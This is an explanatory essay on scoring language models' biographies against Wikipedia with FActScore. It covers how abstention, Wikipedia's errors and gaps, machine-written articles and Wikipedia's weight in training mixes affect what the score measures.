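# Scoring Biographies Against Wikipedia When Models Were Trained on Wikipedia

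## How a biography is scored against Wikipedia

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A common test of its factual accuracy is to have it write short biographies of real people and check every statement against English Wikipedia. Wikipedia suits this test because it is free, covers many people and consists mostly of checkable statements. But language models are also trained on Wikipedia and the many websites that repeat it, so the test compares a model's answer with text the model has very probably processed before.

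Suppose the Wikipedia article on Marta Ellingsen, an invented Norwegian botanist, gives her year of birth as 1931, but the parish register correctly gives 1932. A model that recites the article gets full marks, even for the wrong year, while a model that learned the right year elsewhere loses a mark. Where the article is right, a model that recites it gets the same mark as one that pieced the facts together from many sources.

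Most of what a model can state about a person comes from pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training. Developers feed the model a large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. This procedure does not separate learning a fact from learning a sentence that contains it. Later phases teach the model to answer questions and, in some cases, to abstain (decline to answer or admit that it does not know).

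An evaluator splits the biography into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each claim against English Wikipedia. Because human checking is slow and expensive, evaluators now mostly use an automatic verifier, usually a second language model that judges whether Wikipedia passages support the claim.

### The FActScore procedure

The best-known test of this kind is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) first ran it with human checkers on three commercial systems. They prompted each system with "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and set aside the answers in which the system abstained. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, then split each remaining answer into claims, and human annotators corrected the splits.

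A separate group of annotators, hired for their experience in fact-checking, looked for evidence in Wikipedia. They started from the page most likely to be relevant and could move on to others. They marked a claim "irrelevant" if it had nothing to do with the request or only elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim. Otherwise they marked it "supported" or "not supported". They were instructed to ignore their own knowledge and every source outside Wikipedia, and to choose "not supported" when Wikipedia had no evidence either way. The "not supported" label therefore covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and unverifiable claims, which it neither supports nor contradicts.

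The score of a single answer is its factual precision:

*f*(answer) = supported claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

The score of the model is the average of *f* over the prompts to which the model responds:

FActScore(model) = average of *f*(answer), over all prompts on which the model did not abstain

Suppose a model writes that Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist, born in 1931, who studied mosses, taught at the University of Bergen from 1962, and won the Holt Medal, a prize for research on plants. The answer splits into eight claims.

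| Claim | Her (invented) Wikipedia page | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Her year of birth was 1931 | 1931 | Supported |
| She was Norwegian | Agrees | Supported |
| She was a botanist | Agrees | Supported |
| She studied mosses | Agrees | Supported |
| She taught at the University of Bergen | Agrees | Supported |
| She began teaching there in 1962 | 1964 | Not supported |
| She won the Holt Medal | No mention | Not supported |
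| The Holt Medal is a prize for research on plants | Depends on the claim before | Irrelevant |

Five of the eight claims are supported, so the answer scores 62.5%. The irrelevant claim stays in the denominator, which lowers the score. She may in fact have won the medal, and the parish register still gives 1932, but neither affects the score. Suppose the model then writes only four claims about a second person, all of them supported, and abstains on a third person. The second answer scores 100%, the third is excluded, and the model's FActScore is the average of 62.5% and 100%, or 81.25%. If the abstention had counted as zero, the FActScore would have been about 54%.

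### Assumptions and the choice of people

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the reference supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the reference neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies because these mostly contain specific, objective statements and cover people who vary widely in nationality, profession and fame. They chose Wikipedia because it covers people reasonably well and is reasonably self-consistent.

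The first assumption held up fairly well. When two annotators labelled the same answers, they agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for the search service PerplexityAI. The second is harder to accept, because a claim about a person's nationality counts as much as a claim about what made the person famous, and the splitting can give a model credit for the same fact several times. In an example the researchers gave InstructGPT to follow, one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins is split into separate claims that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he held that role in 1969.

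Min and colleagues say openly that their score measures whether claims are supported by a particular source that the user of the score has chosen to trust, not whether they are true in general. That definition is defensible, and much of the trouble comes from later readers who take "supported" to mean "true". Wikipedia's errors and gaps make that inference unsafe.

The human evaluation used 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, drawn from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They were sampled evenly from twenty groups, defined by five levels of frequency and four world regions, so that obscure people would be represented as well as celebrities. A person's frequency was the larger of how often they occur in Wikipedia and how many views their page receives. Even the "very rare" people in the sample, on whom all three systems did much worse, therefore have Wikipedia articles,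 and their rarity is measured by Wikipedia's text and page views.

### The results of 2023

The systems in the human evaluation are long out of date, but the figures are still the usual point of comparison.

| System | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Supported, with abstentions as zero | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.3% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 50.0% | 58.3% |
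| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 64.9% | 71.5% |

Part of ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT comes from abstention. ChatGPT was almost 16 points ahead on the answers it gave, but only about 8 points ahead when abstentions are counted as zero. The effect is larger in a more recent pair of OpenAI models, which *Why language models hallucinate* compares on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. If only attempted answers are counted, as in FActScore, accuracy rises from about 24% to about 46%, although the newer model gave slightly fewer right answers.

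Short answers have a similar advantage, since FActScore measures precision and ignores recall, the share of the important facts that an answer covers. An answer that says only "She was a botanist" gets a perfect score if Wikipedia supports the claim. Min and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to report the abstention rate and the number of claims with the score. According to the FActScore software's release notes, as reproduced by Safety CLI, a later version penalizes very short answers by default, so two published FActScores may use different formulas.

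PerplexityAI's result is the most relevant to the reciting model. The service looks things up before it answers. Min and colleagues note that it should have scored perfectly if it had copied the right Wikipedia page, but it scored 71.5%. Of the 30 unsupported claims they examined, a third contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia on a word, number, date or name, and some others concerned facts that the page would surely have mentioned if they were true. But about one in six were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia, such as a journalist's praise of an actor repeated as fact. Copying is therefore a very good strategy under this test, but a model can still lose points by copying carelessly.

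### Automatic verifiers

Human checking cost about four dollars per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. For each claim, it retrieves five passages from the subject's page in a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023, then prompts a language model to judge whether the claim is true or false given those passages. One variant adds a second check, which hides the words of the claim one at a time and estimates from the reference how likely each hidden word is. In this variant, a claim must pass both checks to count as supported.

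The passages are essential. ChatGPT gave its own biographies a score of 90.1% when it judged them without any passages, compared with 58.3% from human annotators. With passages, its estimate fell to 65.1%. A verifier without a reference relies on its own memory, which in this case had also produced the errors.

With a suitable verifier for each system, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human score. Both scores are averages, so wrong decisions in opposite directions cancel out. The close match is therefore better evidence for the ranking of models than for the verdict on any particular claim.

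The automatic version then scored twelve models' biographies of 500 other people, along with human-written biographies, which scored well above every model's. Min and colleagues took the human-written biographies from DBpedia, a database that volunteers build by extracting content from Wikipedia, so they were very likely Wikipedia's own text or something close to it.

### Current use

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaces the commercial models in the procedure with freely available ones: Olmo splits the answers into claims and Gemma verifies them. Its scores for stored biographies from ten of the older models correlate at over 0.99 with the original scores, but the absolute values differ. The same GPT-4 biographies score 73.1% or 59.9% with the two original verifiers and 50.1% with OpenFActScore. A FActScore quoted without its verifier is therefore of little use as an absolute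 number, even if the ranking of models is stable.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) used the same 183 people, again with Wikipedia as the reference, and added a measure of recall. All six models tested did worse on recall than on precision. Even so, precision was very low, at 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. This model is unlikely to have been four times worse at biographies than the ChatGPT of 2023. The low score more likely reflects a lack of evidence, since the retrieved passages yielded only about 11 facts per person on average.

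Researchers also use Wikipedia-checked biographies to train models. *Factuality on Demand*, by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), adds an instruction to the original prompt to give only information the model is, say, 90% confident about. They removed the least certain claims from biographies of 500 people, trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on the edited biographies, and tested it on 183 other people. When they asked for complete accuracy, 23.6% of the trained model's answers contained only supported claims, up from none before training.

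*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) uses the English Wikipedia pages of about 9,000 people both to prepare training data and to score the results. The best training method raised a Mistral model's share of supported claims from 29.6% to 76.6% on people it had not trained on. Claims per answer fell from 63 to about 10, so supported claims per answer fell from roughly 19 to 8. Abstentions rose from 1% to 29%. The model became much more careful, but there is little sign here that it knew more about anyone.

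Some evaluators keep the biography prompts but change the reference from Wikipedia to the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests in which a model checks the claims by browsing the web. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used web search results to compare five training methods on 495 of the prompts.

*It's All Training* (2026) provides the clearest recent example of overlap between training text and reference. It trained small models on synthetic text, most of it questions and answers that other models had generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. It then asked the trained models about the subjects of 500 of those articles and checked their claims against the same articles. Precision was the share of supported claims among those either supported or contradicted, excluding unverifiable claims. The largest model reached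 82% precision and abstained on 20% of the subjects. On 600 subjects whose articles were not used in training, precision fell to 62% and abstention rose to 67%. *It's All Training* interprets this as a sign that the score tracks what the model knows. The result is equally consistent with the score tracking which articles were used in training, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish in a model trained this way.

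A high score from an ordinary model has two possible explanations. The model may have learned facts about people, from Wikipedia among other sources. It could then state them in other words, answer questions that ask about them differently, and do about as well on equally documented people who have no Wikipedia page. Or it may have memorized one much-repeated text and be reproducing it, mistakes included, in which case its score would drop once the question, the person or the reference departed from that text. Most models probably fall somewhere in between, and FActScore alone cannot show where, because it gives a claim the same label however the model came by it.

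## Agreement with Wikipedia and truth

Every claim in a biography is either true or false, and the reference either supports it or does not. These two distinctions sort the claims into four cells. Let P(supported and true) stand for the share of all claims that are both supported and true, and likewise for the other cells. The score adds up the two cells of supported claims, and the share of true claims adds up the two cells of true ones:

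score = P(supported and true) + P(supported and false)

share of true claims = P(supported and true) + P(unsupported and true)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the cell that both contain:

score − share of true claims = P(supported and false) − P(unsupported and true)

The score is therefore too high by the falsehoods that the reference supports, and too low by the truths that it does not support.

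Take a model that makes 30 claims. Wikipedia supports 21 of them, one of which is false. It does not support the other nine, four of which are true. (Irrelevant claims count as unsupported here, as they do in the score.)

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Unsupported | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The score is 21/30, or 70%, while 24/30, or 80%, of the claims are true. The formula gives the same gap: 1/30 − 4/30 = −3/30, or −10 percentage points. An evaluator who reports the 70% knows only the row totals and would need evidence from outside the reference to divide each row into true and false claims.

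The score could equal the share of true claims even if many labels were wrong about which claims are true. If four of the 21 supported claims were false instead of one, both percentages would be 70%, but eight of the 30 labels would be wrong about whether the claim is true.

### When the model has learned from the reference

A few mistakes in an answer key usually don't change how students rank, because students who never saw the key all lose about the same marks. The ranking can change if one student has memorized the key. Some models are in that student's position because they were trained on the Wikipedia text they are scored against.

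Suppose Wikipedia is wrong about 2% of the facts that a set of biographies covers. One model copies Wikipedia perfectly. Another learned the correct facts from other sources and gets every fact right.

| Model | Supported and false | Unsupported and true | Score | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Wikipedia | 2% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Learned the correct facts elsewhere | 0% | 2% | 98% | 100% |

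The copying model scores higher but is less accurate. If neither model had learned from Wikipedia, the same 2% error rate would have lowered both scores by about the same amount, because a model rarely makes Wikipedia's particular mistakes by chance.

Reference errors can distort the comparison only by a limited amount. Let *e* be the reference's error rate, and suppose the copying model makes its own errors in a share *c* of its claims and the other model in a share *d*. Ignoring the few claims affected by both kinds of error, the copying model scores 1 − *c*, with 1 − *c* − *e* of its claims true. The other model scores 1 − *d* − *e*, with 1 − *d* true. The score therefore misranks the models only if *c* and *d* differ by less than *e*, and it shifts the gap between them by 2*e* in the copying model's favor, or four points in this example. Reference errors of that size could not have produced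 the 16-point gap between ChatGPT and InstructGPT in 2023.

Gaps in Wikipedia can distort scores more than its errors do. A model that only copies Wikipedia never produces a true claim that Wikipedia lacks. A model that also draws on other sources may often produce such claims, and each one counts against it. If they make up a tenth of its claims, its score falls another ten points behind.

A model may still learn Wikipedia's mistakes even if it also trains on text that gets the facts right. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested the effect of conflicting data on small models trained from scratch on math problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest of the main models put 59% of its probability on the correct solution, compared with the 50%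 expected from matching the training frequencies. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models showed no such preference.

Krestnikov repeated the comparison on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. After training on an even mix of original and altered text, the models rated the original paragraph as more likely in only 46% to 49% of pairs. In the mathematical setting, the model's preference for the consistent false version rose sharply with its frequency, from 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the training text to 90% when it made up 80%. A wrong birth year that many websites have copied from Wikipedia is both consistent and frequent. Krestnikov makes no claim about production models, which are far larger, but the experiments offer no reason to expect that training alone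 would correct such a mistake.

### How often Wikipedia is wrong

The 2% in the example is invented but plausible. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for statements in English Wikipedia that contradict each other. They drew 700 atomic claims at random from a copy dated 1 November 2024. Their system, CLAIRE, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting passages and flagged 44 of the claims. Human checkers confirmed 23 of these, which is 3.3% of the 700 claims (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The researchers call this a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

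Some of the conflicts concern people. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article says he was born in February 1902, which makes him 34. Under FActScore's human procedure, an annotator who reached the Niemeyer article could mark the wrong age as supported. The automatic version reads only the subject's own page, so it would probably reject the claim in a biography of Costa. But reading only one page doesn't help when that page contradicts itself. Min and colleagues found that the article on Tim Fischer, once Australia's ambassador to the Holy See, gives his start year as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table, so a claim with either year has support.

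The 3.3% contradiction rate does not translate directly into a share of false claims, because when two statements truly conflict, at least one is wrong, but the sampled one may be right. If the sampled statement were wrong half the time, contradictions alone would imply that about 1.7% of Wikipedia's claims are false. That figure could be too high, since one wrong date can conflict with several correct ones. It could also be much too low, since it leaves out every mistake that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts, such as the invented date for Marta Ellingsen.

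Semnani and colleagues also classified 331 confirmed inconsistencies from well-maintained articles. More than half (54.7%) were numerical, and 42% of these were off by exactly one, often in a date or year, details that are common in biographies. Inconsistencies also affect evaluation. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims that annotators had checked against Wikipedia, 7.3% of those labelled as supported could have received the opposite label if the annotator had used a different article.

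Studies that compare Wikipedia biographies with outside sources are older and more favorable to Wikipedia. *Wikipedia as a Data Source for Political Scientists* (Brown, 2011) reviewed thousands of articles on candidates, elections and officeholders, and found that they were almost always accurate but that omissions were extremely frequent. According to International Business Times' *Wikipedia a reliable place for political education*, 230 of the 246 major-party candidates for governor between 1998 and 2008 had articles, and all the biographical information Brown could verify in them was accurate.

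A less favourable comparison, Rosenzweig's *Can History be Open Source?* (2006), found that Wikipedia tended to be less accurate than *American National Biography Online*, a specialist work. According to the Institute for the Future of the Book's *rosenzweig on wikipedia* (2006), Rosenzweig took 52 of the specialist work's 18,000 entries and looked up the same subjects in Wikipedia and in Microsoft's encyclopedia Encarta.

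Candidates for governor and people with an entry in a national biography are prominent, so their articles attract editors. Neither study measures accuracy for people like the "very rare" ones in the FActScore sample, and both describe the Wikipedia of 15 or 20 years ago. Still, Brown's result suggests that, for well-known people at least, Wikipedia's omissions are a larger problem than its errors.

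Sources outside Wikipedia are not always independent of it. *Can we cite Wikipedia? (2025)* describes cases that Dalby documented in 2009, in which mainstream media picked up fabricated statements from Wikipedia. The statements later reappeared in Wikipedia with the media reports cited as sources. A model could learn such a falsehood from news reports without training on Wikipedia, and an evaluator who checked it against the news would wrongly confirm it.

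### What happens to rejected claims

Min and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on true claims that Wikipedia does not support. They took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about rare and very rare people, searched the web for evidence, and found support for three. One was about the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books listed but her Wikipedia article did not mention.

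Three out of 30 is 10%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 27%. The effect on the score depends on how many claims the evaluator rejects. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. If a tenth of the rejected claims were true, the share of true claims about the rarest people would be about 24% rather than 16%, while the share for the best-known people would rise by only two points. Min and colleagues nevertheless judge Wikipedia's coverage to be high, because it contained most of the important information they could find anywhere on the web.

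The full breakdown of their 30 rejected PerplexityAI claims shows how varied the "not supported" label is.

| Reason for rejection | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a sentence on a word, number, date or name | 10 | Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year (Wikipedia: Pitcher of the Week) |
| Contradicts a sentence in some less direct way | 3 | James II was William Waldegrave's grandfather (Wikipedia: the grandfather of an 18th-century ancestor) |
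| Missing from a page that should mention it | 7 | Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charities |
| Subjective | 5 | A journalist's praise of Chadwick Boseman, repeated as fact |
| Irrelevant | 1 | Little information about Zamfir Arbore is available |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | Sajid Nadiadwala won several awards for best debut director |
| Annotator's mistake | 3 | Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* |

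If Wikipedia is right, the 13 contradicted claims are false. The seven missing ones are less certain, since the annotators judged them false because Wikipedia doesn't mention them. That inference is reasonable for a film role, which both the actor's page and the film's page would normally list, but weak for gifts to charity. The five subjective claims don't fit any of the four cells, because they are neither true nor false in the required sense. The three claims the annotators mislabeled belong with the supported claims. Arbore's work for *Românul*, for example, appears on the newspaper's page but not on his own.

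PerplexityAI repeated a false Wikipedia statement about the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala. A table in Wikipedia correctly listed one award for best debut director, for the film *Kick*, but the running text credited him with "various" such awards and cited a news article that did not support this. The annotators rejected the false statement only because Wikipedia also contained the correct version. Without the table, they would have had every reason to mark the statement as supported.

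PerplexityAI is a search service, so this is an example of copying a page rather than recalling one from training. It shows that Wikipedia's mistakes reach readers through language models, but it does not measure how often a model without search repeats them.

### Model-written text in Wikipedia

The calculations so far assume that people wrote the reference independently of the models under test. That has become less true since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors of machine-written text on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set both detectors to flag no more than 1% of articles from before March 2022. At least one detector flagged 207 of the new articles, and both flagged 45. After subtracting the expected false alarms, the researchers estimated that at least 4.36% of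 the new articles contained significant machine-written text.

The flagged articles had fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general (0.67 versus 0.97) and far fewer links to other pages. Among the 45 that both detectors flagged, eight promoted a business or other organization and eight promoted a view on a contested subject. One user created three flagged articles on Albanian history within a day, including a biography of the military leader Elez Isufi. Wikipedia's volunteers later removed the pages and banned the user.

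These figures cover only new articles, which are a small part of Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu et al., 2025) examines existing articles by tracking words that language models use especially often, such as "crucial" and "additionally", and estimates the models' influence at about 1% in some subject categories. The estimate varies with the choice of words, and because it measures style, it cannot distinguish the rewording of a correct sentence from a made-up fact.

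The most informative evidence on factual accuracy comes from Wiki Education, which brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), Wiki Education describes running a detector on 3,078 articles that participants in its programmes had created since 2022. The detector flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT, and staff spent a month checking these against their sources. Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. Wiki Education reports that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

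Claims of this kind may be true or false, and readers cannot tell which from the cited sources. A FActScore annotator would not notice the problem, because the procedure does not include checking Wikipedia's footnotes. One model's guess can therefore become evidence for the same guess by another model. This can happen even if the second model never trained on the article, because models trained on similar data tend to guess alike.

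Huang and colleagues simulated how such dependence can affect a ranking, using translation rather than biographies. In a benchmark built from Wikipedia sentences, they replaced the human reference translations with translations by GPT-4o-mini. They then scored other systems by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference. On the original French references, a system from Helsinki-NLP beat one from Facebook by 88.39 to 87.04. With the machine-written references, the Facebook system won by 96.75 to 89.40, although neither system had changed. This is an extreme case, since a model wrote the entire new reference.

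404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that Wikipedia's editors adopted a policy on 20 March 2026 that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with some exceptions. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) lists assisted translation and minor copyediting among the permitted uses. In Wiki Education's student programme, the share of added content that the detector flags has fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. The organization has no good way to estimate how much machine-written text the detector misses.

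An evaluator can avoid most of this by using an old copy of Wikipedia. FActScore's original copy dates from April 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared. But an old copy goes out of date, so true claims about later events count as unsupported. The open web is more current, but it also contains text from models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content (2026)* estimates that 32.8% of English-only web pages contained model-written or model-edited text in August 2026.

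### Two defences of the score

None of this is an objection to the score as Min and colleagues define it, which measures agreement with a source the user trusts. Sources often conflict, and there is no single list of truths to check against. Under their definition, the model that copies Wikipedia perfectly deserves its 100%, and the mistakes it copies are faults in Wikipedia.

The definition suits a publisher who wants short biographies that agree with Wikipedia, or a search service that summarizes the page it has found. For these purposes, copying is desirable and training overlap does no harm. The definition also allows a fair comparison of how closely two systems follow the source. It does not support the claim that one model is more truthful than another or stores more knowledge about people. It also depends on users' trust in Wikipedia. They may have good reason to trust a much-edited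 article on a governor, but less reason to trust a new article whose footnotes nobody has checked.

A different defence starts from the training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates factuality (correctness about the world) from hallucination, which it defines by what the model had access to. An *intrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the text in the prompt, and an *extrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. In one example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names the Tokyo Games. The answer is wrong because it is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination.

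If the aim is to detect extrinsic hallucination, the reference ought to be in the training data. Bang and colleagues chose Wikipedia for this reason and left out web search because it would have brought in facts the model had no chance to learn. Their LongWiki test requires answers of at least a paragraph on subjects from well-rated Wikipedia articles and checks the claims against Wikipedia. They also report refusals as failures because the model should have learned the material, whereas FActScore leaves abstentions out of the average. Precision among 13 models, all from 2024, ranged from 38% to 71%.

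Training overlap is a requirement of this test, and a model that repeats Wikipedia's mistakes is right to get full marks. The defence is weaker for the claims that Wikipedia does not support. Bang and colleagues state that content is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and Wikipedia is only one part. Replacing truth in the four-cell formula with presence in the training data makes the consequence plain:

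score − share of claims found in the training data = P(supported, not in the training data) − P(unsupported, in the training data)

If the model was trained on all of the reference, the first term on the right is close to zero, but the second is not. A model that learned Marta Ellingsen's correct birth year from a digitized parish register would lose a mark, even though the year was in its training data. The score is then a lower bound on how much of an answer agrees with the training data, so it is useful for tracking whether a change makes a model invent less, provided the change does not also alter how much the model draws on sources other than Wikipedia. The score does not measure truth, which Bang and colleagues explicitly leave to other tests.

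The defence also requires Wikipedia to have been in the training data, which Bang and colleagues presume for most modern models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs? (2026)*, which adopts the same distinction, points out that nobody has generally established that the answers to popular question sets such as SimpleQA are in a model's training data. The presumption is much safer for Wikipedia, and can be checked for some models using their published training mixtures.

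## How much of the training text is Wikipedia

Developers who publish their training mixtures usually list Wikipedia as a very small source. It supplies well under 1% of the training text for the newest large open models. A model may still process each article many times, because developers repeat some sources.

### Weight and passes

A source's weight is its share of all the tokens a model trains on. A pass is one complete run through the source. A simple formula connects the two:

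passes = weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

Soofi S, a German-English model from a German consortium, is a good example because its developers published unusually complete figures. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) put English Wikipedia at 10 billion tokens. Its weight in the training mix was 0.217% in the main phase of about 20 trillion tokens and 0.317% in a later phase of about 6.58 trillion.

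Main phase: 0.217% × 20 trillion ÷ 10 billion ≈ 4.3 passes

Later phase: 0.317% × 6.58 trillion ÷ 10 billion ≈ 2.1 passes

The model therefore processed each article about 6.4 times, although English Wikipedia made up only about one in 400 training tokens. The developers had planned five passes for the main phase, but the run used 20 of the 23 trillion tokens they had prepared. These figures are approximate because the source sizes come from public dataset descriptions that count tokens in different ways.

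### Published figures

The idea that Wikipedia is weighted heavily in training data comes from older training mixes. Wikipedia made up 3% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020), 1.5% of EleutherAI's open dataset *The Pile* (2020), and 4.5% of the training text for Meta's *LLaMA* (2023), which used Wikipedia in 20 languages.

The Allen Institute for AI describes two more recent recipes in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025). NVIDIA describes another in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and Droste and colleagues list that recipe's weights next to their own. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a much smaller mixture, for research models of up to 2.5 billion parameters.

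| Model or dataset | Training text | Size of Wikipedia source | Weight | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | 3 billion tokens | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile | 1,254 GiB, counting repeats | 6.4 GiB | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| LLaMA | 1.4 trillion tokens | 83 GB | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| OLMo 2 7B, main phase | 3.9 trillion tokens | 3.7 billion tokens | 0.09% | 1 |
| OLMo 2 7B, late phase | 50 billion tokens per run | 3.7 billion tokens | 7.11% | about 1 |
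| Olmo 3 7B, main phase | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3.69 billion tokens | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, late phase | 100 billion tokens | No articles | 0% | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, main phase | 23.5 trillion tokens | Not given | 0.6% | Unknown |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, late phase | 1.5 trillion tokens | Not given | 1.3% | Unknown |
| Soofi S, main phase | 20 trillion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 0.22% | 4.3 |
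| Soofi S, late phase | 6.58 trillion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 0.32% | 2.1 |
| Research model, 2.5B | 50 billion tokens | 3.6 billion tokens | 6.0% | 0.8 |

The OLMo rows include Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks. For GPT-3, the formula gives 3.0 passes rather than the published 3.4, probably because OpenAI rounded the weight and the size.

Wikipedia's share has fallen mainly because training corpora have grown much faster than Wikipedia. Between GPT-3 and Soofi S, total training text rose almost ninetyfold, while Wikipedia's share fell to about a twelfth of what it had been. But the amount of Wikipedia text each model processed, counting repeats, rose from about 10 billion tokens to about 64 billion.

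The number of passes through Wikipedia depends on the length of training as well as on Wikipedia's share of the text. Wikipedia was 6% of the research model's training text, but the training run was too short to cover all of Wikipedia once. The training run for Soofi S covered it more than six times, even though it was only about 0.24% of the text.

Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, one month before FActScore's reference copy, so where an article is in both, the training text and the reference are nearly the same. But the developers used only 4.24 million of the 6.67 million documents in their Wikipedia and Wikibooks collection in the main phase of training. That left out more than a third of the documents, although the model may have processed copies of them from other sources.

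OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable figures for their leading closed models. They do not disclose how heavily they weight Wikipedia, the date or size of the copy they use, or how many passes they make over it. They also do not disclose whether they concentrate Wikipedia late in training, how thoroughly they remove duplicates, or how much of its text they have models rewrite. Nobody outside these companies can therefore work out the number of passes for the models most people use.

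Models that anyone can download are often little better documented. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) note in *Apertus 1.5* that even the strongest of these models typically come without their training data or recipes. Droste and colleagues complain that most releases give little more than a total token count.

### Concentration late in training

Developers often save their best data for the end of training, when they make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model. The clearest case is OLMo 2 7B, where Wikipedia's share of the training text rose from 0.09% in the main phase to 7.11% in the late phase. The developers ran the late phase three times from the same starting point, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the three models. Each of the three was trained on Wikipedia about twice, once during the 3.9 trillion tokens of the main phase and once during the 50 billion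 of the late phase.

For the larger OLMo 2 models, the developers ran three late phases of 100 billion tokens each, with Wikipedia at 3.57%. A fourth, of 300 billion tokens, had Wikipedia at 4.86% and went through it four times. *OLMoE* (2024) lists the same 100-billion-token mixture for a related model. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, the late phase of OLMo 2 reuses the Wikipedia text from the main phase unchanged. The model therefore trains on the same wording again, which makes memorization more likely.

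NVIDIA follows a similar plan with a milder increase. It switched to mostly high-quality sources, giving Wikipedia as the example, after 94% of training for Nemotron 3 Nano and after 80% for the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). In *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), such sources dominate after 60% of training. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the switch raised Wikipedia's weight from 0.6% to 1.3%. If NVIDIA's copy of Wikipedia were the same size as the one in Soofi S, these weights would amount to about 16 passes through it, the most of any model in the table.

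Olmo 3's developers left Wikipedia articles out of the late phase. Instead, they added 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions and answers that a model had generated from Wikipedia passages. These made up 3% of the late phase, so counting only the articles would miss most of the Wikipedia material in Olmo 3's training.

### Indirect routes that repeat Wikipedia's facts

Wikipedia's license lets anyone republish its articles, and many websites do, so a crawl of the web picks up copies. Developers try to remove these copies. Olmo 3's developers started with 38.7 billion web documents and cut them to 12.8 billion by deleting exact copies. They then deleted near-copies, such as pages that differ only in a header or footer, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words), keeping at least one copy of each.

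These numbers cover the whole crawl, so they do not show how many copies of Wikipedia survived, though some probably did. The developers looked for near-copies within 32 separate portions of the data, so two near-copies in different portions could both remain. The search would also miss a website that restates an article in its own words or borrows a single sentence from it. The developers prepared the Wikipedia collection separately from the web pages, so one web copy could remain alongside the original.

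Olmo 3's developers repeated the web pages that scored best for quality, up to seven times. A web copy of a Wikipedia article could therefore occur more often in the training text than the original, which the model processed at most once on average.

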